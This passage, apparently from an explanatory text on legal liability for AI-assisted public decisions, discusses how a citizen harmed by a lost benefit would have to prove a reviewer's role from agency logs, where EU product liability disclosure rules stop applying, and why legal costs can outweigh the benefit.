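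The injured person's claim also depends on what they can prove. The agency's logs would record when Ben opened the answer and when he approved it, but the citizen may not know that there was a reviewer. The EU's product liability rules let courts order a company to hand over such evidence, but only for the kinds of damage the rules cover. For a lost benefit, the citizen may need a lawyer to obtain the logs, and the lawyer could easily cost more than the benefit.
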